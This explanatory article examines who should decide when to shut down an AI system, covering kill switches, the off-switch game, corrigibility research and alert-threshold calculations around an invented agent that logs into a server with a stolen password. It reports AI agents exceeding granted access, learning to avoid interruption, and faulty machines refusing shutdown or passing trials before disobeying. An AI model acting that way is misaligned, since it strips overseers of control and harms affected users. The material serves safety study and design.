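# Whether people or machines should decide when to shut down an AI system

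## What is decided when an AI system is shut down?

A shutdown switch for an AI system is any means of halting it quickly. It may end one task on one computer or cut off a model for everyone who uses it. Newspapers and legislators usually call it a kill switch, a term from factories, boats and trains, where the switch stops a machine as fast as possible, even if that damages it. Interest in the switch has grown with AI agents, which are models that can use tools to run code, log in to other computers and work for hours without a person watching. USA Today reported in September 2026 that members of both parties in the US Congress had introduced bills that would require developers to keep a switch.

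Even if an AI system has a working off switch, a person or machine must still decide when to use it. That choice is the trigger decision, and the person or team entitled to make it is the overseer. Overseers can notice a problem too late, hesitate, be talked out of acting, or have a financial reason to leave the system on, so some people want to automate the decision. But an automatic trigger can misfire or be attacked, and an AI that controls the trigger may have the same faults as the system it is meant to shut down, or may be that system.

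### A working button that nobody pressed

The law professor Perez (2026) starts *The Law of Stop* with the red button beside an escalator. Stopping an escalator is about as easy as a stop can be, because the hazard is in plain view and pressing the button takes no expertise or permission. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

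That was a miss, which is a dangerous event that triggers no alert or no shutdown. The opposite error is a false alarm, which is an alert or a shutdown when nothing dangerous is happening. A false alarm that suddenly stops an escalator can also injure the people riding it.

Perez concludes that a switch is a technical artifact, while stopping is an institutional practice. Someone has to decide who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. None of the answers is obvious for an AI agent, whereas for an escalator they are so obvious that nobody needs to write them down. Even so, the riders showed that obvious answers do not guarantee that anyone acts.

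### Five steps, from the first sign to the restart

To use a shutdown switch well, someone or something has to notice a problem, verify it, authorise a stop, carry it out and later allow a restart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a shorter sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, which leaves out the restart.

In an invented case, a software firm leaves an agent running overnight to speed up the firm's tests and gives it one server to work on. At 2:10 a.m., the agent's account logs in to a second server, which nobody gave it.

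The login leaves a line in a log. Unless a person is reading that log at 2:10, or a program is scanning it for this kind of entry, nobody will notice it before morning. Large AI companies have the same problem on a greater scale. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for restricting AI models after their release, warns that developers may face more monitoring data than they can handle.

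Suppose a program does catch the login and wakes the engineer on call at 2:15. She has to verify that something is wrong, because a colleague may have widened the agent's permissions that afternoon and forgotten to write it down. Reading through the agent's commands takes her 15 minutes, and the agent keeps working while she reads. She could skip the check and stop it at once, but that would mean more false alarms. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a stop doesn't have to wait for a full explanation, since automated limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

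By 2:30 the engineer on call is fairly sure that the agent found a password in a configuration file and used it. She now needs to know whether she is allowed to stop the run. It belongs to another team, it has used two days of computing, and a customer is waiting for the result. If the firm never settled whether she can end another team's run, she will probably phone a manager and wait. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a company establish what triggers a restriction and who has the authority to impose it during the preparation phase, long before any incident. Verifying and authorising are both part of the trigger decision, and in this case they have taken far longer than the stop itself will.

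At 2:50 she ends the agent's process, but a job the agent started on the second server keeps running until she finds it and cancels the stolen password. She also has to save the logs, because whoever decides whether to restart the agent will need them.

After an AI agent is shut down, somebody must decide whether it may run again, and on what evidence. Rule-makers have mostly neglected this step. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume. The omission probably also distorts the decision to shut down. An engineer who expects weeks of argument over a restart has more reason to let the agent keep running than one who knows she can restart it the next morning.

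Different people can control different steps of a shutdown, as in an episode that Perez recounts. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government authorised the stop, and Anthropic carried it out while disputing that the evidence justified it. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited.

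### What "shutdown" can mean

The words "kill switch" cover very different acts. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* uses a narrow sense: *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines the switch as something that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. At the other end, USA Today treats the phrase as a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an agent. Most of what people have in mind falls under four headings:

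- Ending a run. The operator stops one task, and the model stays available for everything else.
- Throttling. The operator caps how much the system can do in a given time, for example the number of outputs per hour.
- Suspending access. The operator shuts out a user or a group of users, or takes away an agent's passwords and network connection.
- Withdrawing a model. The developer takes it off the market for everyone and, in the extreme case, destroys it.

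O'Brien and colleagues add restrictions on features, such as filtering a model's outputs, and on high-stakes uses. They also describe a hypothetical incident in which throttling is enough. A company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists then discover people using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it again several months later. All of these measures assume that the developer controls access. Once anyone can download and run a model, they are largely unenforceable.

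An overseer needs less evidence to justify a partial stop than a full one. In the server case, the engineer could cut the agent's network connection at 2:15 on suspicion alone, and wait until she was sure before ending the run. Anthropic had no such intermediate option in June, so a concern about some users led to a withdrawal from all of them.

Some AI systems have no single off switch. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that stopping a system in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", by cutting the power or blocking the internet connection. But an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the newspaper that a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code, can sit on several computers at once, and can switch to another company's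 model when the first company cuts it off. According to Nguyen, only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that disconnecting a model on known infrastructure is often practical and effective. They worry that stopping one component may leave the process it belongs to running elsewhere. The party that can stop the activity in one place may not know where it comes from. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was in this position when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

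### The red button of 2016

The argument over who should decide grew out of research on a separate problem, how to keep a machine from learning to avoid its own off switch. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied this problem in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They focused on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

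"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside, which earns it nothing. These interruptions give the robot a growing incentive to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to teach it that. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch.

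The paper illustrates the mechanism with a small calculation. An agent gives each step's reward half the weight of the previous step's. One action earns 0.9 every time and never exposes the agent to interruption, so repeating it forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ... = 1.8. Another action earns 1 each time and would be worth 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where the operator can force the agent into a move that earns 0. If the operator does so at least half the time, the second action is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of its environment will therefore choose the first action and avoid the state where it can be interrupted.

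Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour. A function I, with values from 0 to 1, expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption, and a number θ caps the probability that one takes place. The agent then behaves according to this mixture:

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (the agent's own policy)

The interruption policy might be to stop moving, or to step back from a cliff. The aim is for the agent to keep learning as if it would never be interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong prove, under standard assumptions, that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already does this, because it learns from the best next action available whether or not the agent takes it. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, including forced ones, so it needs a small change. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether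 every learning algorithm can be fixed in this way.

The proofs don't cover how to choose the right moment to stop an AI system, although press coverage presented the work as a machine for stopping dangerous AI. *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence* (Myers, 2016) is typical. The paper opens with a human operator pressing a big red button, but the formal trigger can also be a program that recognises that a robot is at the edge of a cliff, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) wrote of "human or automatic overseers". In both cases the trigger comes from outside and is taken as given. The definition of safe interruptibility requires the property to hold for any function I, so the theorem holds even if the trigger is badly chosen.

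Arnold and Scheutz address this gap in *The “big red button” is too late*. They grant that the technical proposals work and ask what an agent has to do before someone presses the button. If the operator waits for bad behaviour to begin, how much harm will be done before the shutdown? If the operator should act earlier, how would anyone detect the danger, and how much risk would be enough to "license a shutdown"?

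Arnold and Scheutz propose that software, rather than a person, decide when to shut down an AI system. A testing layer sits underneath the software that runs the system, where the system cannot detect it. From time to time, this layer copies the system, places the copy in a simulated world and gives it an ethical test. In their example, a rescue robot is scored on how many wounded people it reports, and it has learned that wounding healthy people raises its score. The copy would attack someone in the simulation, and the layer would shut down both the copy and the original. Arnold and Scheutz concede that passing the test does not prove a system ethical. Someone also has to decide the right answer to each test beforehand, so people still make much of the judgement, but earlier.

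### Six ways to assign the decision

Several arrangements fall between an operator with a button and a hidden layer that tests and stops the system by itself. The table applies six of them to the server case.

| Arrangement | Who or what makes the trigger decision | What happens after the 2:10 login |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides unaided | The overseer, from whatever she happens to see | An engineer reads the log at nine and ends the run |
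| A machine alerts and a person decides | The overseer, after an alert | A program wakes the engineer, who checks and then decides |
| Default-to-stop rule | The overseer, but her silence counts as a stop | The engineer has ten minutes to clear the login before the agent halts |
| Fixed-limit trip | Whoever set the limit, in advance | The second login ends the run at once |
| A separate AI monitor decides | Another AI system | The monitor reads the agent's commands, classes them as a break-in and ends the run |
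| Self-shutdown | The system itself | The agent detects that it has left its own server and stops |

A default-to-stop rule halts an activity unless a person clears it within a set time. If an engineer sleeps through her phone, the rule shuts the agent off by 2:25 a.m., whereas a simple alert would leave it running until morning. The rule also ends harmless runs when the person replies too slowly.

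A fixed-limit trip fires when a measured quantity crosses a limit set in advance. Here the quantity is the number of logins to servers outside the permitted one, and the limit is zero. The trip is fast but cannot distinguish the use of a stolen password from access that a colleague permitted without documenting it. An AI monitor, an AI system that watches another and raises alerts or stops it, might be able to. The same monitor can also just alert a human overseer, who then decides whether to shut the system down. In the fifth row of the table, the monitor itself controls the shutdown.

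In practice, people and machines can share these decisions. A firm can let a fixed limit cut the agent's network connection and leave the engineer to decide what happens to the run. Who decides can also change without anyone intending it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without enough checking. An engineer who approves every alert by reflex is in effect letting the program that sends the alerts make the trigger decision.

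Self-shutdown, where the system decides when to stop, is easy to confuse with corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* credits corrigibility to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. A perfectly corrigible agent could halt the moment an engineer tells it to, without ever detecting that it was on a server it should not be using. Another agent might reliably stop itself whenever its own checks find a fault, but still resist an engineer who sees a danger those checks miss, or who is simply mistaken.

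## Should a machine defer to a person who makes mistakes with the switch?

Suppose the engineer in the server case orders the agent to stop, but she is wrong, because a colleague did widen the agent's permissions that afternoon. A perfectly corrigible agent would stop anyway, and the customer would needlessly lose two days of work. One might prefer an agent that could recognise her mistake and carry on, and that agent looks more attractive the more often engineers make such mistakes.

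*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a machine can either leave a person in charge of its shutdown switch or bypass her, and the paper works out which choice serves her better. Most later work on the question changes one of the paper's assumptions.

### The game with a perfect judge

The off-switch game has two players, a person and a machine. The machine can take an action worth an amount U to the person, and its only goal is to get her as much value as possible. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the machine has only a probability for each value U might take. The person knows U exactly.

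The machine moves first and has three options:

- Act. The machine goes ahead without asking, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- Wait. The machine announces the action and lets the person decide. If she allows it, the result is worth U, and if she presses the switch, it is worth 0.

U measures how much better or worse the action is than switching off, so giving a shutdown a value of zero doesn't imply that it is harmless.

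A person with perfect judgement allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. If the machine waits for that person's decision, it keeps every good outcome and gets 0 in place of every bad one. If it acts without waiting, it gets the bad outcomes too, and if it switches itself off, it loses the good ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both if the machine thinks U could be positive or negative.

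Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Alice's digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for her. As far as it can tell, the booking's value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

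If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by half a point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The person's choice of whether to switch the machine off gives it information about U, the value of its action to the person. A lightning strike could also halt the machine, but it is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so a machine that pursues the person's interests has good reason to install a lightning rod.

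### What mistakes do to the calculation

"The Off-Switch Game" does not assume that everyone has perfect judgement. It gives the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argues that it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car may well have a fault, but a toddler is unlikely to recognise it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting for a perfect overseer, who allows the good case and blocks the bad one, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting for an imperfect overseer is still better than acting without asking if her mistakes lower that value by less than 2.

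Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the action's value. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 9 × (1 − e), and a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 2e. Waiting is then worth 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

If the action is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4, acting yields −2 on average, so the machine would do better to switch itself off, which yields 0. Waiting for the person to decide yields 6 − 14e on average, which is better than switching off as long as the person's error rate e is below 3/7, or about 43%. The table shows two more cases with the same gain and loss.

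| Probability that the action is good | Best choice without the overseer | Value of waiting | Waiting pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Act, for 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.9 | Act, for 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.6 | Switch off, for 0 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.3 | Switch off, for 0 | 3 − 17e | 18% |

The more confident a machine is that an action is good or bad, the less human error it tolerates. For example, a machine that puts the probability of the action being good at 0.3 is fairly sure that the action is bad, and it would switch itself off rather than defer to a person who might mistakenly allow the action.

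The table follows a general rule. Let G be the probability of a good outcome times its gain, and L the probability of a bad outcome times its loss. Waiting for the overseer is better when the overseer's error rate e is below min(G, L)/(G + L). This limit is never more than one half, so the machine never benefits from asking an overseer who does no better than a coin toss.

The example gives the overseer a single error rate, but she may be more prone to false alarms than to misses, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, keep the two apart. They find that the machine's best choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. (Their printed theorem has a slip in its last term, where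 the chance of a correct decision about a bad action stands in place of the chance of a wrong one. The proof has it right.)

If the overseer has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, waiting for her in the 0.9 case is worth 9 × (1 − f) − 2m. An overseer who catches every bad action but also stops a quarter of the good ones brings this down to 6.75, less than the 7 the machine gets by acting alone. An overseer who never stops anything also yields 7. Compared with acting alone, a confident machine therefore loses nothing through an overseer's misses but a lot through her false alarms. At 0.6, the first overseer is still well worth waiting for, because waiting yields 4.5 and the alternative yields 0.

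Real overseers probably don't err at a fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable she is. In the 0.9 case with β = 5, she wrongly stops the +10 action 12% of the time but allows the −20 action only 2% of the time, and waiting is worth 7.9. With β = 10 her error rates rise to 27% and 12%, waiting falls to 6.3, and the machine does better to act. The formula simply assumes that people get better as the stakes rise. Whether they do, at two in the morning with a customer waiting, is a matter for experiments.

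For this kind of overseer, and a machine whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

σ² × (the overseer's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess)

The person's responsiveness is how sharply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, U, averaged over the values the machine considers possible. The subtracted term is what the machine would lose if her interventions were as unrelated to U as a lightning strike would be. Waiting is worthwhile only if she is responsive enough, and the machine uncertain enough about U, to make up for that loss.

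Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also prefer to model a person who has trouble telling apart options of similar value. They object that Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as one who is trying to make herself worse off. In their own model, the machine learns the person's preferences from examples of her choices, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. They again find that the machine has no reason to leave its switch alone unless it is uncertain about her preferences.

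Neth points out that even if Alice makes no mistakes, the assistant might mishear her, taking a yes for a no or the reverse. In the second hotel example, the assistant gains only half a point by asking, even if it always hears her correctly. If it mishears her with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate of just over 1% makes booking without asking the better choice.

A designer could partly solve this by making the machine more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding more uncertainty makes the machine more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

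### When the machine knows better

The off-switch game gives the machine one chance to ask about one action. Over many rounds, a machine can learn enough about a person to correct her mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives an order at every step and sometimes gives a poor one. The machine estimates her preferences from all her orders so far, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

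If a machine has the right model of a person who isn't perfectly rational, it does better by inferring what she wants from all her orders than by obeying each one. Any single order may be a mistake, but mistakes tend to cancel out over a hundred orders. The machine must sometimes disobey to get this benefit, because a machine that always obeys can never do better than its orders. In the long run, it gains more from disobeying a person who makes more mistakes, though it takes longer to learn what she wants. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

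A machine can have reason to go around a person even if she never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that she knows everything relevant. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and the machine has obtained a piece of code for the job. She knows which version of the operating system she has. The machine doesn't, but it knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

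| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always waits for the person's decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average value over the four combinations of version and code type is then 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, and she keeps the same rule, the average rises to 7/4. This is the best policy, and it bypasses her half the time even though she judges perfectly in both arrangements.

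Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side has all the information the other has, that side can decide alone and nothing is lost. In the server case, neither side does. The engineer can find out whether a colleague granted access, while the agent has the details of what it has been doing. If the agent could pass on all its information, the engineer could decide alone.

Giving the person more information, but not all of it, can make the machine wait for her less often. In a variant of the file example with three system versions, the machine's best policy is to always wait if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, its best policy is to wait with one type of code and run the other without asking. A person who knows this policy can infer from the wait which type of code the machine has, and seeing the whole version number lets her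 make better use of that inference. Garber and colleagues find that letting the machine send her a limited message can also make it wait less.

These results assume that asking does not reduce the payoff, that the game lasts one round, and that both sides pursue the same payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoff in the model may not include everything the person cares about, so a machine that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff may do her a disservice.

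### When the machine has the fault

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent paper on human override, summarises Milli and colleagues' result by saying that blind obedience "is not optimal for an agent with a good model". The result depends on the model being good. In simulations, Milli and colleagues also tested models that left out some feature of an action that the person cares about. A delivery robot, for instance, might take account of speed and cost but not noise. A machine with such a model disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Including unnecessary features did much less harm, because the machine became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

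Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the machine obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain those orders. If the model often can't, the machine keeps obeying. They conclude that designers should aim for machines that judge when to obey, but that for now it is crucial for machines to err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly a faulty machine can behave in a game based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine learns a person's goals while helping her. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and can give orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of a minus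 sign, which would make the machine value the −50 outcome at +54.

The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend. The uncertainty doesn't help, because the risky action looks better to the machine than the safe one whether it is worth 2 or 54. The machine therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders. She loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so she can expect to lose overall.

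Carey then adds a shutdown option that the machine can decline. This doesn't help, because the faulty machine declines it. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can order the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The only change is that the machine no longer decides whether to obey the shutdown order.

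Carey writes that without near-perfect programming, the theorems about uncertain machines "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". Hard-coding a shutdown command fails if the machine can avoid situations where the command works, and Carey finds that several ways of rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown also have problems. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and keeps working even if they have made large errors in the rest of the system.

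The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. Carey describes a machine whose model of the world doesn't distinguish between two actions, one better than the other. During the trial, the person always orders the better action, which matches the machine's predictions perfectly, so the machine passes. It then takes over and performs the worse action every time. If the better action is to shut down, the machine will never obey the order to do so.

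Even a machine with the right values can have reason to avoid the overseer's information. Neth notes that the original result needs a machine that maximises expected value and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Designers may instead want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and by its own standards such a machine is sometimes better off avoiding information that might mislead it. Correct updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines will have to approximate it. A machine that allows for errors in its own updating can have reason to turn down free information.

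Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The off-switch game therefore shows what an ideal machine should do, but not whether a present-day agent will stop when an engineer tells it to.

### Does human error justify leaving the decision to the machine?

In the worked example, the machine supplies every number, including its 90% confidence in its action and the engineers' 25% error rate. If these numbers are accurate, the example supports letting the machine go ahead without the engineers, because their error rate is above the limit of 18%.

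Suppose the machine is overconfident, and actions it rates at 0.9 are good only 60% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11 × 0.25 = 6.25, so it acts for an expected gain of 0.75. But acting is actually worth −2, and waiting is worth 6 − 14 × 0.25 = 2.5. The machine therefore loses 4.5 points by acting, even though it estimated the engineers' error rate correctly.

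The machine's estimate of the engineers' reliability is also likely to be wrong. Suppose it records their stops and counts each one it disagreed with as a mistake. An overconfident machine will disagree with many stops that were right, so its record will make the engineers look worse than they are. A sound machine with careless engineers could end up with much the same record as a faulty machine with careful ones. In both cases the calculation would favour ignoring the engineers, even though they are the only protection anyone has against the faulty machine.

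A company installs a shutdown switch for the occasions when the machine is wrong, and a switch that works only with the machine's agreement offers little protection on those occasions. The engineer's own beliefs may well be worse than the machine's over all decisions, but the switch still matters because the machine can sometimes be wrong without knowing it.

The argument for discretion is stronger if someone other than the machine estimates how reliable the machine and the person are. The firm could test the agent on past tasks to see how often the actions it rates at 0.9 turn out well, review past shutdown orders to see how many were mistaken, and then decide in advance which orders the agent may question. Similarly, a car manufacturer can decide not to give toddlers a switch, so the car doesn't have to assess its passenger. But tests can miss a fault that appears only in unfamiliar conditions,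 so even a well-tested agent is poorly suited to decide whether to obey a shutdown order.

Human error is a good reason to improve the overseer or to replace her with something that doesn't share the machine's faults, but a much weaker reason to let the machine overrule her. If three engineers each err a quarter of the time, independently, and decide by majority vote, they will be wrong about 16% of the time. This is below the 18% error rate at which a machine that is 90% sure should stop asking.

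But waking three engineers takes longer than waking one, and the game has no penalty for the delay. Garber and colleagues note that its main results depend on this assumption. If the worked example included a penalty of just 1 point for asking, the highest error rate at which the machine should still defer would fall by half, from 18% to 9%.

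## When does waiting for a person cost more than a false alarm?

In the server case, 35 minutes passed between the alert and the stop. If the agent was breaking in, it had that long to do more damage. If a colleague had granted it access, the delay gave the engineer time to find that out and save two days of computing. An overseer in her position has to either stop the system now and check afterwards, or check first while it runs.

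### What an alert is worth

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on ambiguous evidence. A detector, which can be a person or a program, decides whether a danger is present. Reporting a real danger is a hit, and staying silent when there is none is a correct rejection. The two possible errors are a miss, which is staying silent about a real danger, and a false alarm, which is reporting a danger that isn't there. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that errors arise because the same evidence can appear with or without a danger. For example, a login to a second server can be a break-in or routine work.

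Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous runs and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe runs. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, so a flagged run has about an 8.7% chance of being dangerous. People can easily mistake the monitor's 95% detection rate for this probability.

The firm can change the balance between false alarms and missed dangerous runs by moving the monitor's criterion, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alert. The table assumes that the monitor scores each run and the scores of safe and dangerous runs follow two bell curves of equal width.

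| Safe runs flagged | Dangerous runs flagged | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Probability that a flagged run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 100 | 45% |

A strict criterion makes each alert far more likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses 19 dangerous runs in 100 instead of 5. Only a monitor that separates the two curves more widely can reduce both errors at once.

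### How likely must the danger be?

Doctors face a similar choice when they have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses two cases to explain the idea of a threshold. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy.

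Pauker and Kassirer turned this intuition into a formula, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

The same formula works for a shutdown. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, C the cost of stopping a safe run, and K the harm that a stop would prevent in a dangerous one. Stopping costs (1 − p)C on average and letting the run finish costs pK, so the overseer should stop if

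p > 1/(1 + K/C)

An alert that is probably false can still be a good reason to stop a run. If a dangerous run would do 20 times as much harm as a wrong stop, the overseer should stop any run with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being dangerous, and a flagged run at 8.7% is well above that threshold. If a dangerous run would do only five times as much harm, the threshold is 16.7% and the overseer should let the flagged run continue.

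Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. If "dangerous" means that the agent has left its permitted server, K must be the average damage over all such runs, including those that would have caused none. If "dangerous" already means that damage will follow, K is the full damage.

### The price of a half-hour review

The threshold formula assumes that no more information is coming. A review provides more, but the run continues during the review. Let h be the harm a dangerous run does per minute and T the length of the review in minutes. Assume for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer.

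Stopping at once costs C if the run was safe, or (1 − p)C on average. Waiting costs hT if the run was dangerous, or phT on average. Waiting is therefore better only if

(1 − p)C > p × h × T

If an alarm has an 8.7% chance of being real and a review takes 30 minutes, the engineer should check first as long as a real break-in would do less damage per minute than about 35% of the cost of a wrong stop. If a wrong stop costs the firm $1,000, that limit is about $350 a minute. A ten-minute review would raise it to about $1,050.

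The formula leaves out damage done before the alert, because neither waiting nor stopping at once can prevent it. It also leaves out the reviewers' time, which comes to 547 hours for the 1,094 alerts. Review time affects the comparison less than that total suggests, because someone also has to examine a stopped run before it can restart.

Reviewers do make mistakes, however. Suppose that they stop 10% of safe runs and clear 10% of dangerous ones, and that a dangerous run they clear goes on for another eight hours before anyone notices. Waiting now costs

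p × h × (30 + 0.1 × 480) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × C

and the limit on h falls from 0.35 to 0.12. Nearly all of the fall comes from the dangerous runs that reviewers clear. In the off-switch game, a confident machine had most to lose from an overseer's false alarms, because its alternative was to carry on. Here the alternative is to stop, so a reviewer who stops too much is at worst a slow version of the automatic stop, while one who clears too much can be far more costly.

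Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a general test of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They calculate the expected value of each option from the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure, then choose the option with the higher value. They do not list time as an input. A firm that applied the test to shutdowns would have to count the cost of delay against the person, as in the calculation above.

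### Harm that grows, and harm that cannot be undone

A constant h suits an agent that is, say, running up a bill, but not one that copies itself to new computers, where each copy makes more copies. The next table gives the longest review worth waiting for, assuming a perfect reviewer and the same p and C as before. In the last column, h is the rate at the time of the alert, and the rate then doubles every five minutes.

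| Harm per minute at the alert | Longest review if harm is steady | Longest review if harm doubles every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.01 | 17.5 hours | 36 minutes |

When harm accumulates at a steady rate, catching the problem at a tenth of the size gives the reviewer ten times as long, but when harm doubles every five minutes, the same early warning adds only 16 minutes. Speeding up the review then helps more than making the reviewer slightly more accurate, because 65 times as much harm occurs during an hour-long review as during a half-hour one.

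Some harm happens all at once and can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database or publishes stolen records. Whether to wait then depends mainly on the chance that a dangerous run takes the irreversible step during the review. If that step would do as much harm as 1,000 wrong stops, the overseer should stop a flagged run as soon as the chance exceeds about 1%. She can restart a run that she stopped by mistake, though with some loss.

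This argument assumes that the stop is reversible. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient files between databases might leave them unusable if someone stops it, and C could then be as large as the harm the stop was meant to prevent.

### Pausing first

As a third option, the overseer can often freeze the run, check it, and then either resume or end it. In the server case, the overseer could suspend the agent's process at 2:15 with its work saved. If the run turns out to be safe, the customer loses half an hour instead of two days.

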